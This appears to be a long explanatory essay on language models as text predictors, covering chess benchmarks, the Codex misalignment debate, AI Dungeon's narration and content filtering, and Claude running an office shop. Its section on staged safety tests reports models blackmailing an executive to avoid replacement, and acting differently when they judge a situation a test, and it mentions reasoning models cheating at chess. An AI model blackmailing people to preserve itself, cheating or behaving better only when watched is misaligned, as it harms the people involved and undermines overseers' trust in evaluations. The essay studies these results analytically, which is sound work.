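A jump in score also has to be larger than chance would likely produce. Chess benchmarks often use about 30 games per setting. If a model wins half its games and draws none, its score over 30 games has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. Two runs under identical conditions will then differ by more than 25 points about one time in 20. This variation is smaller for scores near 0 or 100 percent.

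### Unfamiliar positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) measured the legality and quality of moves separately, whereas Carlini counted both illegal and poor moves as failures. They used three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They made the second by playing ten random moves for each side and keeping only positions that aren't in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten more pieces a side at random on the board. The models received each position in FEN, a one-line notation that lists the pieces rank by rank and gives the side to move, and were asked for the strongest move.

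The researchers measured move quality by centipawn loss, which is how much a move worsens the player's position in Stockfish's estimate, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum. The table shows their results from March 2026 for two models at their lowest reasoning settings, where a model writes little or no reasoning before it answers.

| Model and measure | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
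|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves (%) | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves (%) | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |

The illegal moves are strong evidence of inability, since the rules are the same in every position. Some of Claude's illegal moves may be formatting errors, because 14.4 percent of its answers were not well-formed moves, and these made up almost half of the answers counted as illegal. But Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the moves in a second notation the models had also supplied.

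The legal moves got worse too. With illegal moves excluded, Gemini's average loss was about 12 centipawns in familiar positions and 136 after random moves. Part of that drop could come from the model predicting weak players, but it could also come from the positions being harder. Because a random player also loses more in some kinds of position than in others, Pleiss and colleagues divided the losses of OpenAI's models by those of a random player, and the decline remained. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random player in familiar positions, but did no better than the random player in positions with scattered pieces.

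In tests from September and October 2025, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate reduced its average loss among scattered pieces from about 846 to 299. The parameters were the same, so GPT-5 could play much better than it did when answering quickly. The difference is not a sign of a different aim, because people also play worse when they have to move at once.

Pleiss and colleagues suspect that reasoning mostly amplifies memorized knowledge, since every 1,000 reasoning tokens cut the loss by an average of 22.5 percent in familiar positions but only 3.8 percent in positions with scattered pieces. But they calculated these figures by dividing the total improvement by the tokens used, and GPT-5 used almost 17,000 tokens per scattered position. Even perfect play in those positions would have been an improvement of only 5.9 percent per 1,000 tokens. The comparison is therefore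 little evidence of what kind of thinking the tokens contain.

### Positions that should count as the same

Another way to look for inability is to change how a position looks without changing who is winning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) removed the pawns from 500 positions and rotated the board by 180 degrees. Pawns move in only one direction, so without them, and without castling, rotating a position doesn't change its value. Castling was still possible in 223 of the positions before rotation, but the paper kept only positions that Stockfish scored almost equally before and after.

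Six models, five of which ran without reasoning, were asked to evaluate both the original and rotated chess positions. Each model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 1.6 to 10.6 percent of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated positions as illegal, and in 818 answers they wrongly claimed that one side had more than one king. Imitating a weak player would not produce this misreading of the text. Rotation usually put White's king at Black's end of the board, so the positions' unusual look may have caused the errors.

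Changing only the format had much less effect. When Hu and colleagues replaced the FEN notation for positions from early in real games with a description in words, GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other in 97.4 percent of cases. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest rate, at 54.2 percent. The researchers gave each model each input only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between answers.

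The same researchers gave the models 500 illegal positions and told them to check each one and return no score if it broke the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0 percent of them and DeepSeek Chat 44.2 percent. A model that scored a position with two white kings may have missed the second king, or it may have noticed and given a number anyway because the prompt was mostly about numbers. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the violation and still gave a score. Asking DeepSeek Chat only whether each position is legal would help separate the two explanations. If it recognized that most of the positions it had scored were illegal, inability could not explain those scores.

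### Losing to random moves

Some language models cannot reliably beat a program that picks its chess moves at random. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models against such a program, with each model playing 30 games as Black. On each turn, the model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It did not see the earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or went through ten rounds of conversation without moving.

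Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, won 45.4 percent of their games on average. The other models won 0.7 percent, but they lost only 2.8 percent by checkmate. They lost 71.9 percent of their games because they did not follow the instructions for replying, so the result has more to do with the interface than with chess. GPT-4o followed the instructions in every game and drew 90 percent of them, most of which ran almost to the 100-move limit. It could avoid losing to a random player but rarely managed to checkmate it.

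Kolasani and colleagues then kept the random opponent and changed the interface for two reasoning models at low effort. When the prompt contained the board and the legal moves, and the only available action was to move, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3 to 96.7 percent, with draws counting half. That is more than luck would usually produce in 30 games. Grok 3 Mini's score rose from 61.7 to 71.7 percent, which could easily be luck. All nine changes to the set-up listed in their paper raised o4-mini's score, even removing the list of legal moves, so the original 73.3 percent may have been unlucky. Still, o4-mini could clearly beat a random player most of the time, and the back-and-forth with the tools probably held it back. Nothing in the result suggests that it was imitating weak players.

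### Playing without a board

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models in over 800 games and in tests on single positions. One test gave each model the same 1,000 positions, either as a FEN (a one-line description of the board) or as a long conversation containing the moves so far, from which it had to work out the board. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made legal moves 82.5 percent of the time with the FEN and no list of legal moves, but 44.6 percent of the time with only the conversation. The researchers read its answers and found that it was trying to reconstruct the board and struggling, which is a clear case of inability.

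By contrast, about 72 percent of GPT-4.1's moves were legal in both conditions, but the share among Stockfish's three best moves fell from 29.3 percent with the FEN to 20.2 percent with the conversation. Liu and colleagues observed that it mostly reacted to the last move, which they call laziness. A model that continues the record without working out the position should play roughly like this, making legal but weaker moves. GPT-4.1 is not a clean example, though, because more than a quarter of its moves were illegal in both conditions, and its ratings in full games with a list of legal moves were practically the same, at 1686 and 1699.

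Giving a model a list of legal moves or training it further can add to its ability as well as reveal it. The list spares the model from working out which moves are legal, though not which are good. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, one of the weakest models they studied, on chess discussions, on games from their own competition, and with rewards calculated by Stockfish. Its rating rose from 1335 to 1776, and its share of legal moves without a list rose from 9.8 to 87.6 percent. This training could easily have taught the model chess it did not know. Improvement after a few examples that show only the answer format would be better evidence of a hidden ability.

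### Comparing the ratings

The ratings in these studies are not on a common scale. OpenAI's o3 rated 758 in LLM CHESS at low reasoning effort and 1948 in ChessArena. For LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues tied their scale to the website chess.com. For ChessArena, Liu and colleagues calculated ratings from the games in their own competition, where the random player rated 1524. o3's lead of 424 points over that player gives an expected score of 92 percent. In LLM CHESS, o3 scored 95 percent against a random opponent, so the two studies agree better than the ratings suggest. The same care is necessary with Kaggle's Game Arena, where, according to Liu and colleagues, eight language models competed in blitz-style chess.

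In 2025, none of the models in ChessArena matched Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on Lichess. Newer models have passed that level. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) reported Lichess ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 1822 for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6-Luna. These three general models, all released in 2026, played 32 games each against eight chess programs, at high reasoning effort.

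A standard formula shows how precise such ratings are. If E is the expected score in each game, the standard error of the rating is approximately

SE = (400 / ln 10) / √(Σ E(1 − E))

where the sum runs over all games. A game between equals adds 0.25 to the sum, and a game with a predictable winner adds almost nothing. Many of GPT-5.6-Sol's opponents were far stronger than it was, so its 32 games add up to only about 3.7. This gives a standard error of about 90 points, and a 95 percent range of roughly 1900 to 2250. The 130 points between Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol could therefore be luck.

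With long reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna reached a chess rating close to what users estimated in 2023 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which simply continued the game record. The comparison is rough because the rating scales differ, but it suggests that how well a newer model plays chess may depend a great deal on whether the prompt looks like a conversation or a game record.

### What a chess network adds to Queen

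Bhaskar and colleagues ran these games to compare the general models with their own system, Queen. Queen joins SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little chess in its training, to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The chess network processes the position, and extra layers let the language model use the network's internal activity as it writes. The researchers trained these layers on questions about positions, then trained the system on explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol. In each of seven further rounds, Queen analysed the positions after its candidate moves, another model combined these analyses into a better explanation, and Queen trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess.

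Bhaskar and colleagues removed the chess network only from an early version of Queen, whose rating fell from 1782 to 514. Novaknown's news article *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the drop as 2,183 points, but that is the difference between 514 and 2697, which the paper reports for a later stage of training.

The figure of 514 is also presumably a floor rather than a real measurement. The researchers gave the same rating to a version that kept the chess network but skipped the training on questions, and to an unrelated model that had lost all 32 of its games. The Elo formula has no finite rating for a player who loses every game. The figure shows only that the system was far too weak for opponents rated 1978 and above.

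A test on 1,000 tactical puzzles is more informative. The early version avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9 percent of them. Without the chess network, it did so in 9.7 percent, although the language model still received the whole position in words and had the same training on questions. The network must therefore have supplied chess skill as well as information about the board. With the network but without the training on questions, the figure was 1.3 percent, so the language model also had to learn to use what the network provided.

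According to Novaknown's report on the paper, the chess network alone rates 2987, which is 290 points more than Queen. Queen doesn't simply copy the network. In positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, it chose a different move than the network did 53.8 percent of the time, though these disagreements did little harm to its play. Queen's strength still comes mostly from the network, so it is not evidence that SmolLM3 had a latent ability to play chess well.

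Queen also shows that asking a model why it made a move can be misleading, because a model can find a good move and justify it with ideas that don't apply to the position. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as a judge, gave Queen's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61, even though Queen's moves were better.

### Whether Codex was misaligned

The same question arises with code. In 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported that Codex, a language model for programming, wrote buggier code when its prompt contained buggy code. They called a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user wants A, even though it is capable of A and can distinguish users who want A from users who want B. "Capable" here means only that some prompt gets the model to produce A. The second condition excludes a model that cannot distinguish a user who wants working code from, say, a teacher who wants faulty code for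 an exercise.

People who think of language models as simulators objected that Codex had done what OpenAI trained it to do. Buggy code tends to follow buggy code, so a good predictor should write more of it. On this view, predicting text didn't include working out what the user meant, and skilled users of GPT-3 had already learned to write prompts whose likely continuation was the text they wanted. Calling Codex misaligned, or unmotivated to help, also suggests that it has motives.

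The reply was that users care whether a model solves their problem, whatever it was trained to do. In the standard examples of specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted. Such a system also does what its training rewarded, and people still call it misaligned. Codex's bugs can still count as misalignment even though anyone who understood its training would have expected them. Saying that a model knows or can do something need not imply that it has goals, since people also say that Google Maps knows about traffic.

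One of the objectors came to accept the word "misaligned" for Codex, and the two sides mostly agreed on how it would behave. One side judged it by the training objective and the other by the task goal. The task goal is the right standard for someone deciding whether to sell a coding assistant, because programmers with bugs in their code most need help. The simulator view is more useful for finding a remedy, since it suggests that changing the prompt may be enough.

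People still disagree about what more capable models will be like. If they remain simulators without motives of their own, people could keep redirecting them through the prompt and might even use them for alignment research. If a model instead becomes an agent whose own goal is to predict well, it might behave like a simulator for now and differently once it is more capable. Codex's bugs cannot settle this disagreement because we would expect them under either view.

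### Whether post-training teaches a model to win

Post-training may not make a chat model play chess to win. Someone who tested GPT-4.5 at chess predicted that chat models would play to win whatever the prompt said about the players, but Gwern Branwen disputed this. He pointed out that post-training on human ratings rewards what raters approve of, usually together with a term that keeps the model close to predicting text, and neither is the same as the chance of winning. A rater might punish illegal moves but prefer an opponent who plays well without being better than the rater. Or post-training might include so few chess games that it hardly affects how the model plays.

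Branwen offered no experiment to support this conjecture. Another user told GPT-4.5 that it was Magnus Carlsen and found that it played roughly like a good club player, but reported no games without that prompt, so it's unclear whether the name helped. The conjecture also seems to fit poorly with the reasoning models that have cheated to win at chess.

A simple test would be to have the same model play the same opponents with no instruction about strength, with an instruction to play as well as it can, and with an instruction to play like someone rated 1200. If it plays much worse with no instruction than when told to do its best, post-training has not taught it to play its hardest by default. If it plays equally well in those two cases but worse when told to play like someone rated 1200, it can imitate weak players but doesn't unless asked.

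## Interactive fiction: the model as narrator

Interactive fiction is a story told in text in which the reader types what a character does next. In older games, a programmer wrote every room, object and outcome in advance, and the game rejected any command it had no rule for. In the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons, a human game master narrates and can respond to anything the players think of. AI Dungeon gave this job to a language model. Writing a plausible next passage is a large part of the job, but a game master also has to keep the story's facts consistent, let players decide what their characters do, and avoid subjects the players don't want.

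### From a typed action to the next scene

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, had the idea for AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. He put a first version online on 15 April, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. It ran on a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the player chose from a menu of actions that the model also wrote. One option was "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance." According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019), after each choice the program gave the model only the opening, the last block of story and the last action.

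In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Walton built a second version on it. He fine-tuned it on stories from ChooseYourStory.com, where people publish branching adventures and the reader picks an action at the end of each page. *Here Be Dragons*, an article about filmmakers who shot one of the game's stories, puts the fine-tuning text at 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. Walton selected stories written in the second person, and a script turned their branches into continuous text. Passages of story alternated with lines giving the reader's choice, such as "> You search for food". After fine-tuning, the model was likely to follow such a line with a passage about the consequences of that choice.

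A person wrote the opening of each game. In one, the player is Ragnar, a wizard who has come to a ruin in search of a powerful book. The opening broke off at the word "but", and the model added that fire had destroyed the book. When the player typed "search for another book", the program changed this to "> You search for another book." It then added the line to the recent text and sent both to the model to continue. Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that the program also removed unfinished sentences and that he had to work hard to control repetition.

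Players could also write narration themselves in a "Story" mode, which did not convert their text to the second person. Latitude, the company Walton founded with his brother Alan, warns in its help page *What is the Story mode and how do I use it?* that first-person text may make the output less coherent, because the company trained its models for the second person.

No part of the program stored where Ragnar was or what he was carrying. The story was the only record, and the model received only the end of it. Latitude later extended that portion to the last eight exchanges and let players pin facts, which the program then sent with every request. After the move to GPT-3, Walton (2020) gave the limit as about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If an action and its result take up 100 tokens, the model receives ten exchanges, or seven if the player has pinned 300 tokens of facts. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure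 AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, criticizes such notes for using up the model's context and still not working well.

Quests, which Latitude added in autumn 2020, also relied on the text. A separate model checked the story for sentences suggesting that the player had reached a goal, such as claiming a sword, so players could complete a quest by getting such a sentence into the story.

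### Genre expectation

The model had Ragnar complain aloud about the burnt book before his player had typed anything. A human game master would usually avoid this, because the player's only part in the game is to decide what the hero says and does. But in a branching story, the hero says and does a great deal between choices, because the author can only offer so many. The model narrated in the style of the branching stories it was trained on. It sometimes even copied text from their web pages. The wiki TV Tropes mentions stray lines such as "The end" and "Click here to continue".

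The model also let players do almost anything. When Ragnar's player asked to see if he could fly, the model had him fall, try again and succeed, all in one reply. In another player's game, a skeleton killed the hero. The player typed that an aura of fire had prevented it, and in the next passage the hero was alive and casting a spell. A commenter in the forum thread *AI Dungeon 2* wrote that the game "specializes exclusively in 'yes, and,'" the rule in improvised theatre that an actor accepts whatever a partner invents and adds to it. The training stories may have encouraged this. Actions in them can fail, but an author has little reason to offer the reader an action that makes no sense in the scene, so the stories contained few examples of a narrator refusing one.

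A model may lose track of facts for several reasons. The essay on Branwen's website mentions characters who change sex mid-scene. If the sentence that established a character's sex was no longer in the text sent to the model, even an excellent writer could only have guessed. If the sentence was still there, the model either failed to use it or gave too much weight to what such characters are usually like.

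In a small experiment, two players tried to play the last surviving unicorn, but the model kept treating "you" as a human being because the heroes of second-person adventures are nearly always people. When they pinned the fact that the player was a unicorn, the model wrote plausibly for one, which showed that it could narrate a unicorn's story.

This tendency to continue a story the way similar stories usually go can be called genre expectation. The model is conditioned on a kind of story, much as a chess header conditions it on a kind of player. This often helps a narrator, since a dungeon should have monsters in it. It becomes a problem when the usual story differs from what the player wants or what the rules of a game require. In one session with GPT-3, a library guard told the player to beat him at chess to get the book. Novelists seldom give all the moves of such a game, and the hero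 tends to win narrowly or by a trick. A narrator that follows genre expectation would write the scene that way however well the player played.

Genre expectations can also lead the model to add sex and violence that nobody asked for. In one game that began with a text about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, the model introduced an explorer who decided to massacre them. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players complained of unprompted sexual themes, for example when they tried to travel by mounting a dragon.

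"Mount" is a word that belongs to more than one genre. Suppose that 2 percent of the stories a model learned from are erotic, and that the word appears in 20 of every 1,000 erotic passages but only one of every 1,000 others. Once the player has typed it, the chance that the story is erotic rises from 2 percent to

(0.02 × 0.02) / (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.29

A game master who knows the players would ignore the second meaning. A model that samples its continuation in proportion to these probabilities will act on it more than a quarter of the time. Once the model has written one sexual sentence, it is more likely to write another.

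The longer a game runs, the more likely the model is to introduce an unwanted theme at some point. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that it happens at least once in 50 replies is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. A developer who tested the game with a few short sessions could easily miss the problem.

### The filter of April 2021

AI Dungeon (2019) announced the game's second version on 5 December 2019 and called the model an "AI dungeon master". Each session transferred a five-gigabyte file, and the bill reached $50,000 in three days. Walton took the game offline until players found a way to share the file among themselves. The game still gained 100,000 players that month and had more than a million by February 2020.

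Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged on Reddit that several players had sent him passages that made them deeply uncomfortable. Latitude added an optional safe mode that removed suggestions containing certain words. According to Wired, some players thought this improved the erotic writing, because the model used more euphemisms and analogies. For a while Latitude also tried a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect". Blocking words did not change the story's genre, and the model used other words that fit it.

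In mid-2020 Latitude offered GPT-3 to paying subscribers under the name Dragon. *50 Years of Text Games* dates this to June and *Wired* to July. By the end of August, the game had more than a million monthly users, according to figures from Walton in *Publishers Weekly*'s "AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons" (2020). OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

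In spring 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some AI Dungeon players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could either write its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex in general and the violence common in adventure games. Latitude wrote its own and launched it on 26 April without telling the players, which Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* describes as its usual practice with changes. It published an explanation the next day.

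The filter stopped players who mentioned an eight-year-old laptop. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said she could not hug her children goodbye in a story about a mother leaving for work. Latitude's staff reviewed private stories that the filter flagged. If a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the forbidden content is rare. Suppose one passage in 1,000 breaks the rule, and a filter catches 90 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 passages, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,998, so only about 4 percent of its flags will be right. The company then has to either have someone read the flagged passages or punish people based on the flags alone. Latitude did both, and it admits that its first filters banned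 players automatically and that some of those bans were mistakes.

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that about 100 excerpts from players' stories had appeared on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* identifies the source as a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content about children. In August Latitude ended its manual review. It also reached an agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), that Latitude's own models would handle any request that triggered OpenAI's filter, and the player could continue.

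Under its later policy, set out in *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude limits what the model may generate and never moderates unpublished single-player stories. Limiting the model suits a narrator better because it stops an unwanted passage whether the player's or the model's words led to it, and the company doesn't have to decide whether the player is to blame.

### Who brought the unwanted material

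The AI Incident Database's *Incident 402* describes these events in its title as players manipulating the game. Some certainly did, but the unwanted material could come from what players sought, from the fine-tuning stories, or from what the base model had already learned from the web.

A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021. In a sample of 188,000, 31 percent contained words that suggested sexually explicit content. Demand was high, and some players wanted more than entertainment. One told Vice that the game helped them deal with the memory of being sexually abused as a child, because they could pause or edit a scene. The 31 percent includes stories in which either the player or the model used such words, so it doesn't show who introduced them. When a Utah Business reporter turned off safe mode and played a princess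 rescuing her kingdom, the story quickly became extremely graphic.

Players had meanwhile looked at the fine-tuning stories, which Walton had left on a public website for a few days in December 2019. In May 2021 a player called Aurora published an analysis of them, *AuroraPurgatio*. The file came from 93 stories that Latitude had picked by hand, and it included sexual assault, torture and the murder of children. Aurora was defending the players against Latitude's accusations and chose excerpts that supported that defense. But Walton had confirmed in 2019 that this was the training data, and Latitude later conceded that it should have screened the file better.

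To show that the models had learned from the file, Aurora typed in the names of its characters, such as Dr. Kovas and Count Grey, and the characters appeared in their old roles. That test is slightly unfair, because typing a name prompts the model to use that character. The stronger evidence is that these characters also appeared in ordinary games, so often that players joked about them. Some of the writers at ChooseYourStory also noticed their characters' names in the game. Invented names like these are rare enough on the web that their appearance points to the fine-tuning. Violent scenes can't be traced this way, because both the stories and the web are full of them.

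Latitude removed the unsafe stories from its fine-tuning data and trained a new model. The new model still generated unsafe content, and Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. Latitude says some players lost their accounts over content they hadn't written. It doesn't report how often unsafe content appeared before and after the change, so we can't tell how much the removed stories had contributed. The base model is a plausible source. Suchin Gururangan of the University of Washington told Wired about a study in which five language models, including one of OpenAI's, all produced toxic text when prompted with text from the web.

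The game's content problems probably began before it switched to GPT-3, although Techdirt dates them to that switch. Wired reports that players noticed the game writing children into sexual scenes in its early months, when it ran on GPT-2. A veteran player found GPT-3 noticeably more creative with sexual themes, so the larger model may have made the problem worse.

A developer could separate the three sources by giving the same harmless openings and actions to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the one trained on the cleaned stories. Any such text from the base model would have come from the web, and the difference between the other two would measure the effect of the removed stories. Text that appeared only in real games would be due to the players. Latitude made no such comparison, and punished players for text that its own choice of stories had made more likely. Walton told Utah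 Business that a traditional game starts with nothing, while an AI game starts with "everything possible" and needs constraints.

### A back door to GPT-3

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave only selected people access to GPT-3, but anyone could subscribe to Dragon. People began using AI Dungeon to find out what GPT-3 could do. They chose the option to write a custom opening, entered a question or a dialogue, and published the answers. One user told Walton that he was seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from OpenAI's own service.

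On 2 August 2020 Walton explained on Twitter why this was a poor test. Latitude used GPT-2 for the first reply to a custom opening, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. Later replies came from a version of GPT-3 that Latitude had fine-tuned on text adventures. The program also blocked certain tokens and, as in any other game, trimmed the replies and limited how much text the model saw. A subscriber replied that he had paid for the premium version specifically to get GPT-3 and asked where Latitude had disclosed this.

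The way a prompt was entered could greatly affect people's conclusions about the model. One player tested GPT-3's ethical reasoning by writing an interview in which a character had to say which of two buttons to press, where button B saved people. He first built up the interview in steps, letting the model write some of the answers. Of ten replies to the final question, seven recommended button B and three gave no answer. He then pasted in the same interview as a single opening. This time, only five of the ten replies made any sense, and only one chose a button, correcting its choice from A to B.

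The player was puzzled, because a text predictor should assign the same probabilities to the same text however it was produced. He concluded that the model's answers depended strongly on the path of the conversation. Others guessed that Latitude was adding something to the player's text. Walton's simpler explanation is that the pasted interview had gone to GPT-2 and the stepwise one to GPT-3, so the player had unknowingly compared two models.

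Even the later replies were weak evidence about GPT-3. Latitude had trained Dragon to continue adventures, so a question about ethics was likely to become a scene in which a character is asked that question, and a wrong or evasive answer may be good fiction. Someone who saw the character choose badly could not tell whether GPT-3 had misunderstood the buttons or written a foolish character. The fine-tuning made a foolish character more likely than it would have been with GPT-3 itself.

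Although the hidden GPT-2 replies made GPT-3 look worse, published samples from AI Dungeon could make it look better than it usually was. A Dragon player could ask for another reply as often as they liked and publish the best one. According to the essay on Branwen's website, models like GPT-3 produce good output when one picks the best of 20 or so. If only one reply in 20 is excellent, the chance of getting at least one in 20 tries is 64 percent.

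A product's name didn't identify the model behind it. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2021) identifies Griffin, AI Dungeon's free model, as GPT-2, but Walton had written in 2020 that basically the whole game ran on GPT-3.

### Staged safety tests as stories

Some critics argue that models behave alarmingly in AI safety research because they follow the conventions of a fictional genre. In a staged safety test, researchers place a model in an invented situation with simulated tools and see whether it does something harmful. *Agentic Misalignment*, a well-known example published by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, the model managed email at an invented firm, and its instructions gave it a goal. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with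 a model that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had already objected to an earlier version of this scenario in *the void*, an essay from the same month. Real inboxes are mostly dull, but almost every detail in the scenario matters to the plot, and a model trained on a lot of fiction can detect that. In stories, a machine that learns of its coming shutdown and of its enemy's secret will use the secret. On this reading, which follows naturally from the simulator view, the models were completing a thriller that the researchers had mostly written. The blackmail would then be little evidence of what the same models do in an ordinary office.

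Lynch and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They wrote that putting so many important facts side by side might have encouraged the models to use them, and compared this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown on stage should later go off. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time.

The usual reply is that an agent's actions do harm even when the model is completing a story. If the email account is real, the executive receives the threat, and nobody can undo it the way AI Dungeon's players could undo a bad turn. Real offices also contain affairs, dismissals and rivalries, so a model that starts acting out a thriller when it finds them together is unsafe there.

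This reply is right about the harm but leaves open how often it would occur. If the models are responding to the tidy plot, blackmail should be much rarer in a cluttered inbox, and we can infer little about its real frequency from the 96 percent figure. If they are responding to the threat of replacement and the means to prevent it, clutter should matter less. The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. A company could reduce story-like cues in its prompts or train the model to behave well in stories about AI, but neither would be enough if the model pursued its assigned goal by any available means.

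The study's control condition helps only a little in deciding between the two explanations. When Lynch and colleagues removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail practically disappeared, although the affair was still in the emails. The compromising secret alone was not enough to cause blackmail. But removing the threat and the conflict also removes the plot, so both explanations predict this result.

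Another of their results is harder to fit with the critics' view. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it stated that it was in a test. If the model had blackmailed because it recognized that the situation was invented, one would expect the opposite. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs, and whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

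Anthropic came closer to an experiment in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's testing. Researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with recognizing artificial situations, much as Karvonen had changed Chess-GPT's record of the players' skill. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. This suggests that recognizing a test can reduce bad behaviour, so a contrived scenario might understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

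Neither result comes from varying the fictional frame itself, and recognizing a test is different from expecting a thriller. A model may behave well when it suspects it is being tested and still follow a plot when it doesn't. To test the critics' explanation, researchers could keep the replacement, the secret and the model's powers the same and change only how much the material resembles a story. One version might scatter the two crucial emails among thousands of routine ones and add other secrets that lead nowhere. Another might present the original emails openly as chapters of a novel but keep the tool for sending messages. If blackmail fell sharply in the cluttered version, researchers would also have to check that the model had found both emails, since it can't use a secret it missed.

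## Assistants given a shop to run or asked for personal advice

Much of what an assistant learns in post-training comes from rated replies to single requests. In an ordinary chat, the person asking is also the person the model should help, and saying yes usually harms nobody, so a quick, friendly yes will tend to earn a good rating.

An assistant's habit of granting friendly requests can persist when it runs a shop, where the requests come from customers and granting them costs the owner money. A message asking for a discount looks much like any other request in a chat, so the model has to take the owner's costs into account every time a customer asks.

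### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop, which the company set up with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The model, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes and email wholesalers, though Andon Labs was playing the wholesalers without telling it. Under its prompt, Claudius had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

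The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The cubes had started as one employee's joke, but others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net worth but did not state the total loss. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

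One employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount, given that 99 percent of the customers were staff. On a can that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, the discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same amount. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again to the next people who wanted a discount.

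Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius far too willing to grant requests immediately, and thought that better prompts and business tools would have prevented many of the mistakes. Claudius did refuse when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. These refusals fit the explanation about training, because developers commonly train assistants to refuse such requests but have little reason to train them to refuse a discount.

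Trying to please customers doesn't explain all the mistakes made by Claudius, the language model running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The six cans cost $15 online, so buying them would have pleased the customer and earned the shop $85. For a time Claudius also told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist, which helped neither them nor the shop.

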